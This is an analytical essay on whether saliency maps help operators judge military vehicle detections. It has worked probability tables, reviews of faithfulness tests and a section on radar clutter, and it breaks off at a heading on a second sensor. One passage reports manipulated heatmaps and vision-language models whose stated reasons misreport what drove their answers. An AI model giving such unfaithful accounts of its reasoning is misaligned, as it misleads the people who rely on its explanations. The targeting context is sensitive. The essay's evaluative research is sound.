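Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose to judge an explanation of a model's output by how much it improves a specified decision. They begin with the best decision-maker imaginable. This reasoner knows how often every combination of image, prediction and explanation goes with each true state of the world, updates without error, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. Let R stand for that expected payoff, X for the image, Ŷ for the model's prediction and Z for the explanation. Their Proposition 1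 is:

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

In words, an ideal reasoner who already has the image and the prediction does no better with an explanation computed from them.

For a given image and prediction, a saliency method produces the same map whether the truck is military or civilian. The map therefore has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the map does not change the odds that the truck is military.

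The formal proof uses a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. If one signal can be produced from another without any new observation of the world, nobody can make better decisions on average with the derived signal than with the original. Economists call the derived signal a garbling of the original. Guo, Ustun and Hullman show that the image and prediction with the map, and the image and prediction without it, are garblings of each other, because adding the map takes only a computation and removing it takes only ignoring it. The two packages must therefore be equally useful for making decisions. An analyst who has read a full report is in a similar position when a colleague hands over a copy with some lines highlighted.

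This argument also holds for D-RISE, whose random masks produce slightly different maps from two runs on the same frame. The random numbers have no connection with who owns the truck, so any given map is still equally probable under both hypotheses.

A corollary in the same paper extends the result to the detector's prediction, which adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has all of the detector's input. Proposition 1 is therefore no more a reason to remove saliency maps from the screen than to remove the boxes, which operators need because they can't watch every road. But it does mean that the map is not a new observation of the truck, so any value it has must come from helping the operator get more out of the sensor data.

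Part of that difference can be technical. If the detector reads raw thermal data with thousands of brightness levels and the operator watches a compressed video, a box or a highlight could pass on information that the video lost. The rest comes from the operator's limits in reading the image. Guo, Ustun and Hullman model a "misinformed" reasoner, who in effect works from a noisy copy of the image, and show that this reasoner can do no better than an ideal one. An operator ten hours into a shift, looking at a truck a few millimetres long on the screen, is in much the same position. An explanation can help such a person if it is easier to interpret than the image.

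The paper also measures how much an explanation helps a reader who uses it alone. The task was to decide from a chest X-ray whether to order an invasive test. Using all the information in the patient data raised the ideal reasoner's payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the best payoff from making the same decision for every patient. LIME and SHAP, which score features by their influence, raised it far less on their own, and less than similar past cases did. A doctor who looked only at a LIME or SHAP explanation would therefore have missed most of the benefit of the patient data.

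### The truck with a highlight

If an operator knows that the detector fired but has not studied the picture, the location of the highlight can have a likelihood ratio other than 1, because it gives the operator information from the picture that they have not yet used.

A highlight is on-target if its brightest region lies on the truck, and off-target if it lies elsewhere, such as on the trees behind. Suppose on-target highlights appear in 95% of correct detections and 80% of false ones. The 80% is high because a false detection usually has a real object inside the box. If the detector mistakes a canvas-backed farm lorry for an army truck, the canvas probably caused the mistake, and the highlight will fall on the canvas.

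An on-target highlight then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, and an off-target one has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.20, or 0.25. These rates apply to trucks the detector has already flagged, so the calculation starts from odds of 4.5.

| What the operator knows | Military trucks | Other trucks | Probability that the truck is military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that it is on the road | 200 | 800 | 0.20 |
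| The detector fired | 180 | 40 | 0.82 |
| The detector fired and the highlight is on-target | 171 | 32 | 0.84 |
| The detector fired and the highlight is off-target | 9 | 8 | 0.53 |

The highlight raises the probability that the truck is military by two percentage points. Many people would guess a much larger rise, because the box and the highlight look like two findings that agree. An operator who treats the highlight as a second, equally good detector multiplies the odds by 18 again, which brings them to 81 to 1 and the probability to 0.99. That operator would expect two or three of the 203 trucks with on-target highlights to be civilian, but 32 are.

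Multiplying likelihood ratios is a mistake when the observations share their errors. Ralston multiplies them only after assuming that correlation between the sensors is negligible, and warns that identity information on a command network can repeat an earlier observation by a similar sensor. A highlight is tied much more closely to the detection, because software computes it from the same frame and the same score. Systems of the kind Bodenmüller describes would automatically count the same evidence twice if an engineer entered the highlight as another source with the detector's own likelihoods. Multiplying is valid for a real second sensor whose errors do not depend on the detector's.

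Whether a two-point rise in probability matters depends on the threshold for firing. Under Schmitt and Schauss's inequality, if the harm of hitting a civilian truck is four times the advantage of hitting a military one, the threshold is 0.8. The probability that the target is military is 0.82 with the detector alone and 0.84 with an on-target highlight, so the on-target highlight doesn't change the decision. An off-target highlight lowers the probability to 0.53, which stops the attack. If each correct attack scores +1 and each mistaken one −4, firing on all 220 detections scores 180 − 160 = 20. Holding fire on the 17 with off-target highlights raises the score to 171 − 128 = 43.

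If the harm is instead nine times the advantage, the threshold rises to 0.9. Both 0.82 and 0.84 fall below it, so an operator who uses the highlight correctly holds fire. The mistaken 0.99 is well above it. An on-target highlight can properly change the decision only if the threshold lies between 0.82 and 0.84.

### Why a highlight casts doubt better than it confirms

In the example, an on-target highlight multiplies the odds that a detection is correct by 1.19, while an off-target highlight divides them by 4. An on-target highlight is weak evidence because nearly every correct detection has one and most false detections do too. An off-target highlight changes the odds more than an on-target one exactly when the on-target rates for correct and false detections add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to 175%.

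The less often false detections get on-target highlights, the more strongly such a highlight confirms a detection. The next table keeps the rate of on-target highlights at 95% for correct detections and varies it for false detections.

| Share of false detections with an on-target highlight | Probability after an on-target highlight | Probability after an off-target highlight |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
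| 90% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.19 |

A highlight should count as much as a second detector only in the last row. The rates there add up to exactly 100%, so the highlight can confirm an identification as strongly as it can cast doubt on one. That row is hard to believe because it would require the detector's mistakes to come almost entirely from the background and almost never from the vehicle. Confusion between similar vehicles is a large part of the problem in targeting, and for those mistakes the rate is more likely to be near the top of the table.

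The operator's average confidence over all possible highlights must also equal the confidence the operator started with. In the main example, 203 trucks at 0.84 and 17 trucks at 0.53 average to 0.82. An operator who gains confidence from an on-target highlight therefore has to lose some from an off-target one. If every possible highlight would raise the operator's confidence, the operator is not using the highlights as evidence.

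An off-target highlight is a reason for doubt, but it is far from proof of error, since 9 of the 17 trucks in that row are military. The detector may have correctly identified an army truck for a poor reason, such as the ruts it leaves in soft ground, so the sensible response is to keep looking.

These calculations assume that the map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the detector relied on. Suppose that half of the maps are unfaithful and highlight the truck nine times out of ten whatever the detector used. The on-target rates become 92.5% for correct detections and 85% for false ones. An off-target highlight now halves the odds that the detection is correct instead of quartering them. The probability that it is correct is 0.69 after an off-target highlight and 0.83 after an on-target one. If no map were faithful, both probabilities would be 0.82, and an operator who trusted an off-target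 highlight would doubt the detection for no reason.

Unfaithful maps are most dangerous when the detector relies on a spurious cue, a feature that appears with the target class in the training images but isn't part of the target. A faithful map would reveal the problem by highlighting an area off the target, but maps can miss such cues. Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, recalls that early enthusiasm for saliency maps cooled after researchers showed how to fool them.

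The other obstacle is that someone would have to measure these rates for a particular detector, mapping method and type of terrain, using trucks whose identity is known. Without measured rates, an operator has only a general impression that off-target highlights are bad. A display could instead show the measured result, for instance that detections with highlights like this one were correct 53% of the time. Hullman finds it ironic that the field often leaves this kind of uncertainty estimate out of "explainable AI".

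### Highlights that lead to something the operator can check

The strongest argument for highlights is that people miss things. The ideal reasoner has already used every pixel, but an operator has not, and a highlight can draw the operator's attention to a feature that settles the identification. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) had paid online volunteers look for fast-food restaurants in satellite photographs. The volunteers found 70.7% of the restaurants with graded shading and 43.9% without help. The shading marked possible restaurant locations identified by a classifier, so it was a detection display and not a saliency map, but a saliency map could help in a similar way by showing operators where to look.

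This also suggests what a highlight should mark. An ordinary saliency map marks whatever moved the score, including things the operator saw at once. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define the value of a signal to a particular person as

R(D, V) − R(D)

where D is the person's own decision and V is the signal. If the operator's judgement already reflects what the signal contains, the difference is zero. They altered SHAP so that its scores reflect this difference, and in an online experiment, people's errors fell by more when they saw the altered version alongside the ordinary one than when they saw the ordinary one alone. On the truck, such a display would skip the wheels and the cab, which nobody overlooks, and mark the thin line above the cargo bed.

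Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For example, a computer reports that a maze has a way through and draws the path, and a person confirms this by tracing the path with a finger. Checking the path is quicker than finding it, so the person can catch the computer's errors without solving every maze. If the path runs through a wall, the drawing is wrong, but the maze may still have a way through.

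Highlights usually don't let a person check whether a model's answer is right. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that a model wrongly labels positive. The model highlights the praise for the special effects, and a person who reads only those words will agree with the label, but the review ends in disappointment a few lines later. Fok and Weld also collected 29 results, and in five of them the human and machine together clearly beat either one alone. In all five, the explanation made the answer checkable. Neither of the two results that used maps on images was among the five.

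They accept that a highlight may be better at exposing a serious flaw, as when a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan highlights a mark outside the lung. In the truck calculation, too, most of the information came from the off-target highlight. But they give two reasons why this rarely helps much. A model can be wrong for a believable reason, like the canvas on the farm lorry, or right for a bad reason, like the ruts behind the army truck. In the second case, the operator has to identify the truck from scratch and has saved no time.

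Guo, Ustun and Hullman think Fok and Weld's standard is too strict, because an explanation that verifies nothing can still be useful: it may correlate with whether the prediction is correct. The off-target highlight, for example, verifies nothing but still lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.53. They are right in principle, but the operator can use that correlation only by knowing the rates. Their own paper points out that a person who doesn't know how predictions, images and true answers are related has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation. Verification requires less of the operator, who needs only to recognise the feature. Until someone measures the rates, Fok and Weld's standard is the safer one for a targeting display.

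The two uses also differ in whether the map must be faithful. Fok and Weld hold that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. That is true when the highlight serves as a pointer, because a gun barrel it leads the operator to is there whether or not the detector relied on it. But an operator who draws a conclusion from the highlight's position needs a faithful map, because the position is meaningless if the map is unfaithful.

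Suppose the highlight falls on a thin line above the truck's bed, and the operator zooms in and sees the barrel of an anti-aircraft gun. If 60% of the military trucks that the detector flags carry a visible gun, and 1% of the civilian trucks it flags carry something that looks like one, the sighting has a likelihood ratio of 60 and raises the probability that the truck is military from 0.82 to over 0.99. This high figure is justified because zooming in collected new data about the truck. The operator would be just as sure after finding the barrel without the highlight, but might have missed it or found it too late.

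Showing a map for only one label may still steer the operator toward that label. Fok and Weld make a similar conjecture about a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. They expect that showing the path to the computer's choice would not help much, but showing the shortest paths to all three exits would. The periscope display by Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB follows the same idea by showing a heatmap for each label. For the truck, a second map for "civilian lorry" might highlight a company's name on the door.

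Now suppose that the truck is plainly civilian, but the operator suspects that it carries rockets and puts the chance at 0.05 from other information. The hypothesis is now about the truck's cargo, so the rates for "military vehicle" no longer apply. The highlight falls on the cargo bed, as it would if the canvas covered flour, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 0.05. Zooming in gives a sharper view of the canvas, but not of what is under it. The truck may sit low on its springs, but a load of cement would do that too. Evidence of rockets would have to come from another source, such as a recording of the truck being loaded.

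## How a highlight can look right and misreport the model

A saliency map is plausible if its highlight convinces a person. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, strictly defines a faithful map as one that marks every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. A map can have one quality without the other because people judge a highlight by where they would have looked themselves. A bright patch on the cargo bed looks right to an operator who thinks cargo beds matter, even if the detector used something else. Researchers cannot directly see what a detector used, so they test maps by damaging the model, planting a cue they control, or removing parts of the picture.

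### Maps that survive the destruction of the model

If a map shows what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests based on this idea. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network can only guess on new images, so if its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the method that produced them can't be explaining how images relate to labels.

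Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the backward pass through the network, failed, and its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Scrambling the top layers destroyed the original pattern of positive and negative credit, but when the researchers plotted only the size of the credit, the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible after they had scrambled several blocks of the network.

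The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the picture shows through even if the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no trained model, and its output strikingly resembled some of the saliency maps. A warm truck on a cool road has strong edges in thermal video, so a method that behaves like an edge detector would highlight it even if the object-detection model had learned nothing about trucks.

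Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accepted the idea of comparing a trained network's maps with a random network's, but objected that most of the test images show a single centred object. If a digit is the only thing in the picture, both maps will highlight it, and their similarity doesn't count against the method. They therefore built tasks where the two maps ought to differ. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one, so it passed. They concluded that the test, done carefully, may be too weak to tell the methods apart.

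Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test favours methods whose maps look different after the model is scrambled, so a method that produces random speckle scores best. They also showed that a faithful map should partly survive when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers ignore the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, and the lake should stay unmarked. When they covered highlighted regions and measured the change in the model's output, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of its 2018 result.

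*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repaired versions of the weight test, one that averages out noise and one that avoids the biased similarity measure. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both original tests to detectors. If every version of the tests finds that a method's maps don't depend on the model, that is still a good reason to keep the method off a targeting display. Passing is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the maps depend on the model in some way, not that a given highlight is right.

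### Limits that hold for whole families of methods

Someone reading a map often wants to know how a small change to the picture would affect the model's output, for example whether darkening one patch would lower the truck's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear cannot reliably answer such questions. A method is complete if its credits add up to the total change in score from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up the separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the credit for its own effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear.

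A model F with one input, the brightness x of a single patch, shows why. The baseline is x = 0 and the actual value is x = 0.5, so by completeness the credit must equal F(0.5) − F(0). All three models below score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, and each continues in the same direction just past 0.5.

| Model | From x = 0 to 0.25 | From x = 0.25 to 0.5 | Credit | If the patch gets slightly brighter |
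|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Score rises from 0 to 0.5 | Rises from 0.5 to 1 | 1 | Score rises |
| B | Score rises from 0 to 1.5 | Falls from 1.5 to 1 | 1 | Score falls |
| C | Score rises from 0 to 1 | Stays at 1 | 1 | No change |

The credit is the same for all three, so nobody can work out from it which model they have. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this holds generally. For any behaviour near the image and any amount of credit, there is a model that has both. It follows that, for any rule that uses only the map,

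specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of flagging a model that relies on the feature, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that doesn't, each measured on the model for which that chance is lowest. A rule with 90% sensitivity has at most 10% specificity. Someone who ignored the map and flagged models at random 90% of the time would do as well.

The theorem requires a baseline some distance from the image and a type of model that can represent functions made of straight segments, as ordinary neural networks can. It concerns the worst case, and training on real data may produce better-behaved models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of three standard image collections. Every method they tried, including plain gradients, was close to random guessing at identifying the pixels that affected the output. But the networks were small and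 the tests were about single pixels, which no operator asks about, so the experiment is weak evidence about a patch the size of a cargo bed. The theorem does extend to groups of pixels, but it does not cover Grad-CAM or D-RISE, since neither makes its credits add up to a fixed total.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the feature, running the model again and checking whether the score moves. Their example tests whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. For one pixel, their formula gives a 92% chance of detecting that the model relies on it after five runs. For ten pixels together, such as a small watermark, they need about 20,000 runs. D-RISE also reruns the detector many times, masking parts of the image, but Bilodeau and colleagues write that nobody has yet established mathematically when such methods are reliable.

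*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose army trucks in the training images nearly always have both a canvas cover and a spare wheel behind the cab. Two detectors trained on those images could be equally accurate while one relied mostly on the canvas and the other on the wheel. A faithful ranking would have to differ between them. After a software update, the highlight might therefore move from the canvas to the wheel even though the detector's accuracy had not changed.

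### Cues that researchers planted

To measure how often maps go wrong in practice, which the theorems don't do, researchers need a model whose reasons they already know. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made such models with photographs of birds. They took pairs of easily confused species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the bird could predict the label. Then they altered every image with one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring a region, so that a network could score well only by using the alteration.

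They trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the credit in a map should fall inside the altered region. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, and no method came consistently close to 100%. The altered regions covered 40% of the image on average, so a map that assigned credit at random would have scored about 40%.

The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was missing. A network can base its decision on something missing, which leaves the map no object to mark. A detector might label a truck as military because its door has no company name, and the operator would probably see a highlight somewhere else. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before anyone relies on it, by training a model that must use a known feature and checking that the maps find it.

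Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether saliency maps reveal a spurious signal when the reader does not know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the maps had moderate to high similarity to the correct answer, scoring 0.65 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. None of the methods reliably exposed the blur, which affects the whole background and isn't a distinct object.

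Adebayo and colleagues then left the tag out of the pictures, as would happen if the user did not suspect it. On hand X-rays, the maps from the tag-reliant network and a clean network had a similarity of 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. The team interpreted this as a failure to warn the user. On their own scale, the results strongly support that interpretation only for guided backpropagation, because the other maps did change. But an operator has one detector and no clean copy to compare it with, so the change would not help them.

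The maps also marked the tag when the network did not use it, scoring 0.46 to 0.61 in similarity to the map expected from a network that relied on the tag. A highlight outside the target may therefore mean only that something conspicuous, such as a bright sign, is near the truck.

The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a classifier that relied on a spurious cue, the median answer was 4 when people saw no explanation of its predictions. It was 3 when they saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, whether or not the researchers had warned them about such cues. The maps made people more cautious but did not get them to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only among people who had received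 the warning and used a tool that tests for named concepts instead of drawing a saliency map.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues after all. Even if that is right, it helps the engineers who test a detector more than the operator, because engineers can train comparison models and study thousands of maps, while the operator has only a few maps of one truck.

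### Faithfulness tests in 2025 and 2026

Most recent studies measure a map's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranks highest, rerunning the model and recording how far the model's score falls. If the map is faithful, the score should fall further than it does after deleting pixels in some other order. The method of deletion matters because blacking out pixels makes an image unlike anything in the training data, which may by itself lower the score. Newer tests fill the gaps by interpolating from neighbouring pixels. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, results also depend on the size of the deleted patches and on whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one. *DeepFaith* (2025) argues that ten common faithfulness scores share an underlying consistency, but its proof fixes how the tester alters the image, which is the step in dispute.

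*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) has one of the more careful designs. It compares each map with one that marks small conspicuous spots without using a classifier, and it compares some of the maps with maps from networks with random weights. It also tests whether the classifier uses the lesion, by filling in the lesion from the surrounding tissue and checking whether the score falls more than when similar shapes elsewhere are filled in. The same test would work on the truck. If painting over the truck with road lowers the score no more than painting over an equal patch of field, the detector was not using the truck, even if the highlight fell on it.

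The results of these newer tests are mixed. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested 17 kinds of map on software that recognises AI-generated pictures, and eight measurably beat a random map. In an earlier run on 60 images only two did, about as many as chance would produce across that many tests. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compared Grad-CAM with a variant, Grad-CAM++, whose highlights fit tightly around the signer's fingers but were less faithful. When the network saw only the region that Grad-CAM++ had marked, its confidence fell by 97% on average, because it had been using the whole hand. An operator choosing between the two displays by eye would probably pick the less faithful one.

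*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested a deepfake detector on fakes from 20 generators and found a correlation of 0.94 between its competence on each generator's fakes and the faithfulness of its Grad-CAM maps. When the detector could not tell real from fake, its maps bore no relation to what affected its score. If truck detectors behave the same way, their maps will be least faithful in unfamiliar terrain or weather, where the operator most needs them.

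For detectors that draw boxes, *EIVE* (2026) compared several saliency methods on transformer models and three image collections. Grad-CAM generally did worse on all four measures, and D-RISE improved on it only in some settings. The paper's own method did best overall, though developers usually tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. According to *PIEDet* (2026), it is hard to guarantee that the map reflects the detector's decision because most of these methods draw the map after the decision, using a separate procedure.

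Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can also give reasons that misreport what affected their answers. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) edited pictures to change the things such models had cited as reasons. On 120 examples, it found substantial gaps between the stated reasons and what affected the answers. An explanation such as "military, because of the canvas cover" therefore needs the same testing as a coloured patch on the canvas. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tries to improve the model by rewarding it in training when its saliency maps line up as they should. After this training, noise in the foreground hurt the model more than it hurt the original version, and noise in the background hurt it less, so it was relying more on the foreground.

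### Radar recognition and the field around the vehicle

Researchers have documented a spurious cue for two decades in MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Sandia National Laboratory gathered the images in the 1990s. Networks name the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time, but the radar returns from the ground, called clutter, differ from one class of vehicle to the next. The same differences appear in the training and test images, so a network can learn to recognize the ground instead of the vehicle.

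Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, leaving a 16-pixel frame of ground. A network trained on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya also cites an earlier experiment in which Belloni and colleagues tested a classifier trained on whole images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they removed the clutter and to 27% when they masked the vehicle.

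Shaya's experiment shows that the clutter contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that an ordinary network uses that information. A network trained on the vehicle alone scored 98.5%. Belloni and colleagues' experiment shows that their network did depend on the clutter, although part of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because the network had never seen a vehicle without a background.

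Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, put a number on the clutter's share of the influence. They divided each image into clutter (C), vehicle (T) and radar shadow (S) and computed a Shapley value for each region. This is the average change in the score v when the region joins whichever others are already visible. For clutter it is

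φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(CT) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(CS) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(CTS) − v(TS)]

where v(CT), for example, is the score with clutter and vehicle visible and the shadow replaced by noise. They tested eight networks, four of which appear here:

| Network | Clutter's share | Vehicle's share | Shadow's share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM-CNN | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
| A-ConvNet | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
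| ResNet50 | 37.8% | 36.5% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXtTiny | 49.7% | 27.4% | 23.0% | 98.2% |

Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% across all eight networks, and the network with the highest test accuracy relied on clutter the most. One cause was that each class had a typical ratio of vehicle brightness to ground brightness, in both the training and test images. When Li and colleagues evened out this ratio, clutter's share fell, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

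The shortcut fails when the vehicle moves to another place. Shaya also trained a network on simple scenes from ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types, and tested it on cluttered ones. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new scenes. A network given only the vehicles reached 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background was lowering the first network's accuracy there. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images had an even stronger background shortcut.

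A faithful map should show when a network relies on background clutter, and sometimes one has. Heiligers and Huizing, whose work Shaya summarises, applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. This is harder for an operator to spot in a single image. Shaya's network did about as well with a 64-pixel square blanked out as with a 96-pixel one, so the information is spread through the clutter and, as with the blurred background in the X-rays, there is no object for the map to mark. The vehicle is bright, so a method that multiplies gradients by pixel values, as integrated gradients does with a black baseline, will tend to highlight it even if the network did not use it.

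### Maps that someone has made misleading

In all of these tests the maps went wrong by accident, but researchers have also made them go wrong on purpose. Adebayo and colleagues cited two such studies as early as 2018. Some researchers changed the picture in ways a person cannot see, and others altered the model. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) moved the heatmaps of vision-language models onto irrelevant parts of the picture without changing the models' answers.

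A test that checks only the detector's labels would miss the manipulation, because the labels do not change. Babadi and Karimipour also found that ordinary attacks, which aim to change the label, did not shift the maps in the same way. Hardening a detector against those attacks therefore does not guarantee that its maps are safe.

An enemy could manipulate a saliency map to put a convincing highlight on a vehicle that the detector had misidentified, or to move the highlight off a real military truck so that the operator dismisses a correct detection. Researchers have produced these effects in the laboratory, where they can edit the image file, but an enemy on the ground has much less control over the picture. The risk is greater if the enemy can reach the model or its supplier. Traditional deception requires no such access. If an enemy builds a plywood truck with a canvas cover, the map may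 highlight the canvas and accurately show the reason for the detection, even though the truck is fake.

### Four combinations of detection and map

The plywood truck shows that a faithful map can accompany a wrong detection. There are four combinations, since a detection can be right or wrong and its map can be faithful or unfaithful. The invented figures used earlier show how often each might occur. The detector flags 180 military trucks and 40 others. Half of the maps are unfaithful, and these fall on the truck nine times in ten regardless of what the detector used.

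| | Faithful map | Unfaithful map |
|---|---|---|
| Right detection (180 trucks) | About 86 highlights on the truck, 4 elsewhere | 81 on the truck, 9 elsewhere |
| Wrong detection (40 trucks) | 16 on the truck, 4 elsewhere | 18 on the truck, 2 elsewhere |

When the detection is right and the map is faithful, the operator can often confirm the target by looking at the highlight. If a faithful map highlights the ruts behind the truck instead, the operator still learns that the detector relies on the ruts and will probably fail on a paved road.

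If the detector is right but the map is unfaithful, a highlight on the truck does little immediate harm. The harm comes later, because the operator sees a sensible highlight, finds out that the truck was military, and learns to trust a map that showed nothing about the detector. If the highlight is elsewhere, the operator may let a military truck go for no good reason.

Wrong detections are easiest to catch when a faithful map highlights something other than the truck, but that happens for only 4 of the 40. For 34 of them, the highlight is on the truck, as it is for most correct detections. A more convincing picture would not help, because the wrong detections would look more convincing too. If faithfulness falls where a detector is weak, as it did with deepfakes, fewer than the assumed half of the wrong detections will have faithful maps.

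The 34 trucks include two different problems. In 18 cases the map is unfaithful, and the detector may have relied on the field or the road. Engineers could find some of these by painting over the truck in the image and rerunning the detector, because a score that hardly changed would suggest that the detector had relied on the background. In the other 16 cases the map is faithful. The detector did use the truck's canvas cover, and painting over the truck would lower the score. These errors are the hardest to catch because the map passes every test. Farm trucks have canvas covers too, so an operator can discover the mistake only from something else, such as a company name on the door or a load of hay.

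## Corroboration by other sensors

A detector may mistake a canvas-backed farm lorry for an army truck, and a saliency map may not reveal the error even if it accurately shows which parts of the image the detector relied on. A different sensor might reveal the error if farm lorries and army trucks differ in what it measures. The second sensor is less helpful if it tends to misidentify the same trucks as the detector.

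### What makes a source independent

Corroboration is support from a second source whose errors do not depend on those of the first. It usually comes from a sensor that measures a different physical property. A shadow can look like a truck on video, but it gives off no engine heat, and a plywood decoy reflects radar differently from a steel vehicle. The resemblance that causes the error on video therefore does not affect the thermal or radar sensor.

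Sensors that work on different physical principles can still make the same mistake. Daylight and thermal cameras record different radiation, but both show outlines, so a farm lorry with an army-style canopy can fool detectors that use either one. Fog degrades both cameras. An enemy can fool thermal cameras and radar together by putting a heater under a decoy's bonnet and metal reflectors on its frame. Engineers may also have trained both detectors on the same wrongly labelled vehicles. But a second daylight photograph can be a real check on the first if it shows the other side of the lorry, because the name on the door is unrelated to the canopy's military appearance.

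Putting several feeds on one screen does not make them independent. Maven combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar data and signals intelligence in one interface, according to Air Force Times. The same article cites Pentagon figures published in 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. When one cause degrades several sources at once, their agreement is weaker evidence than tests on clear days suggest.

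### What each sensor measures

| Source | What it measures | What it can reveal | What misleads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual camera | Reflected light | Shape, colour, markings | Darkness, cloud, paint, decoys |
| Infrared camera | Heat that surfaces give off | A warm engine, recent driving | Sun-heated metal, or ground as warm as the vehicle |
| Radar | Radio echoes | Position, speed, arrangement of metal surfaces | Reflectors on decoys, echoes from the ground |
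| Signals intercepts | An object's or person's own transmissions | Who is talking, and roughly where | Radio silence, staged messages, a phone in another vehicle |
| Identification friend or foe | A transponder's coded reply | That an aircraft is friendly | Broken equipment, wrong codes |
| Non-cooperative recognition | Fine structure in the radar echo | An aircraft's type | Poor viewing angles, types that share an engine |

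One common technique for non-cooperative recognition uses the spinning blades at the front of a jet engine, which make the radar echo flicker. If an engine has 38 blades and turns 100 times a second, the echo flickers 3,800 times a second, and software compares that rate with a library of known engines. The radar needs a view into the intake or exhaust, so the technique fails from the side. It also identifies the type of aircraft but not the country operating it. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, France and Iraq were on opposite sides and both flew the Mirage F1.

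A valid friend-or-foe reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is hostile, as in Ralston's made-up figures.

The first three sources are mainly evidence of the truck's class. They would all correctly show an army-pattern truck even if a building firm now owned it. An intercepted call in which the driver arranges to collect rockets would be evidence of the truck's use, if the operator could tie the call to this truck.

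### The truck with a second sensor

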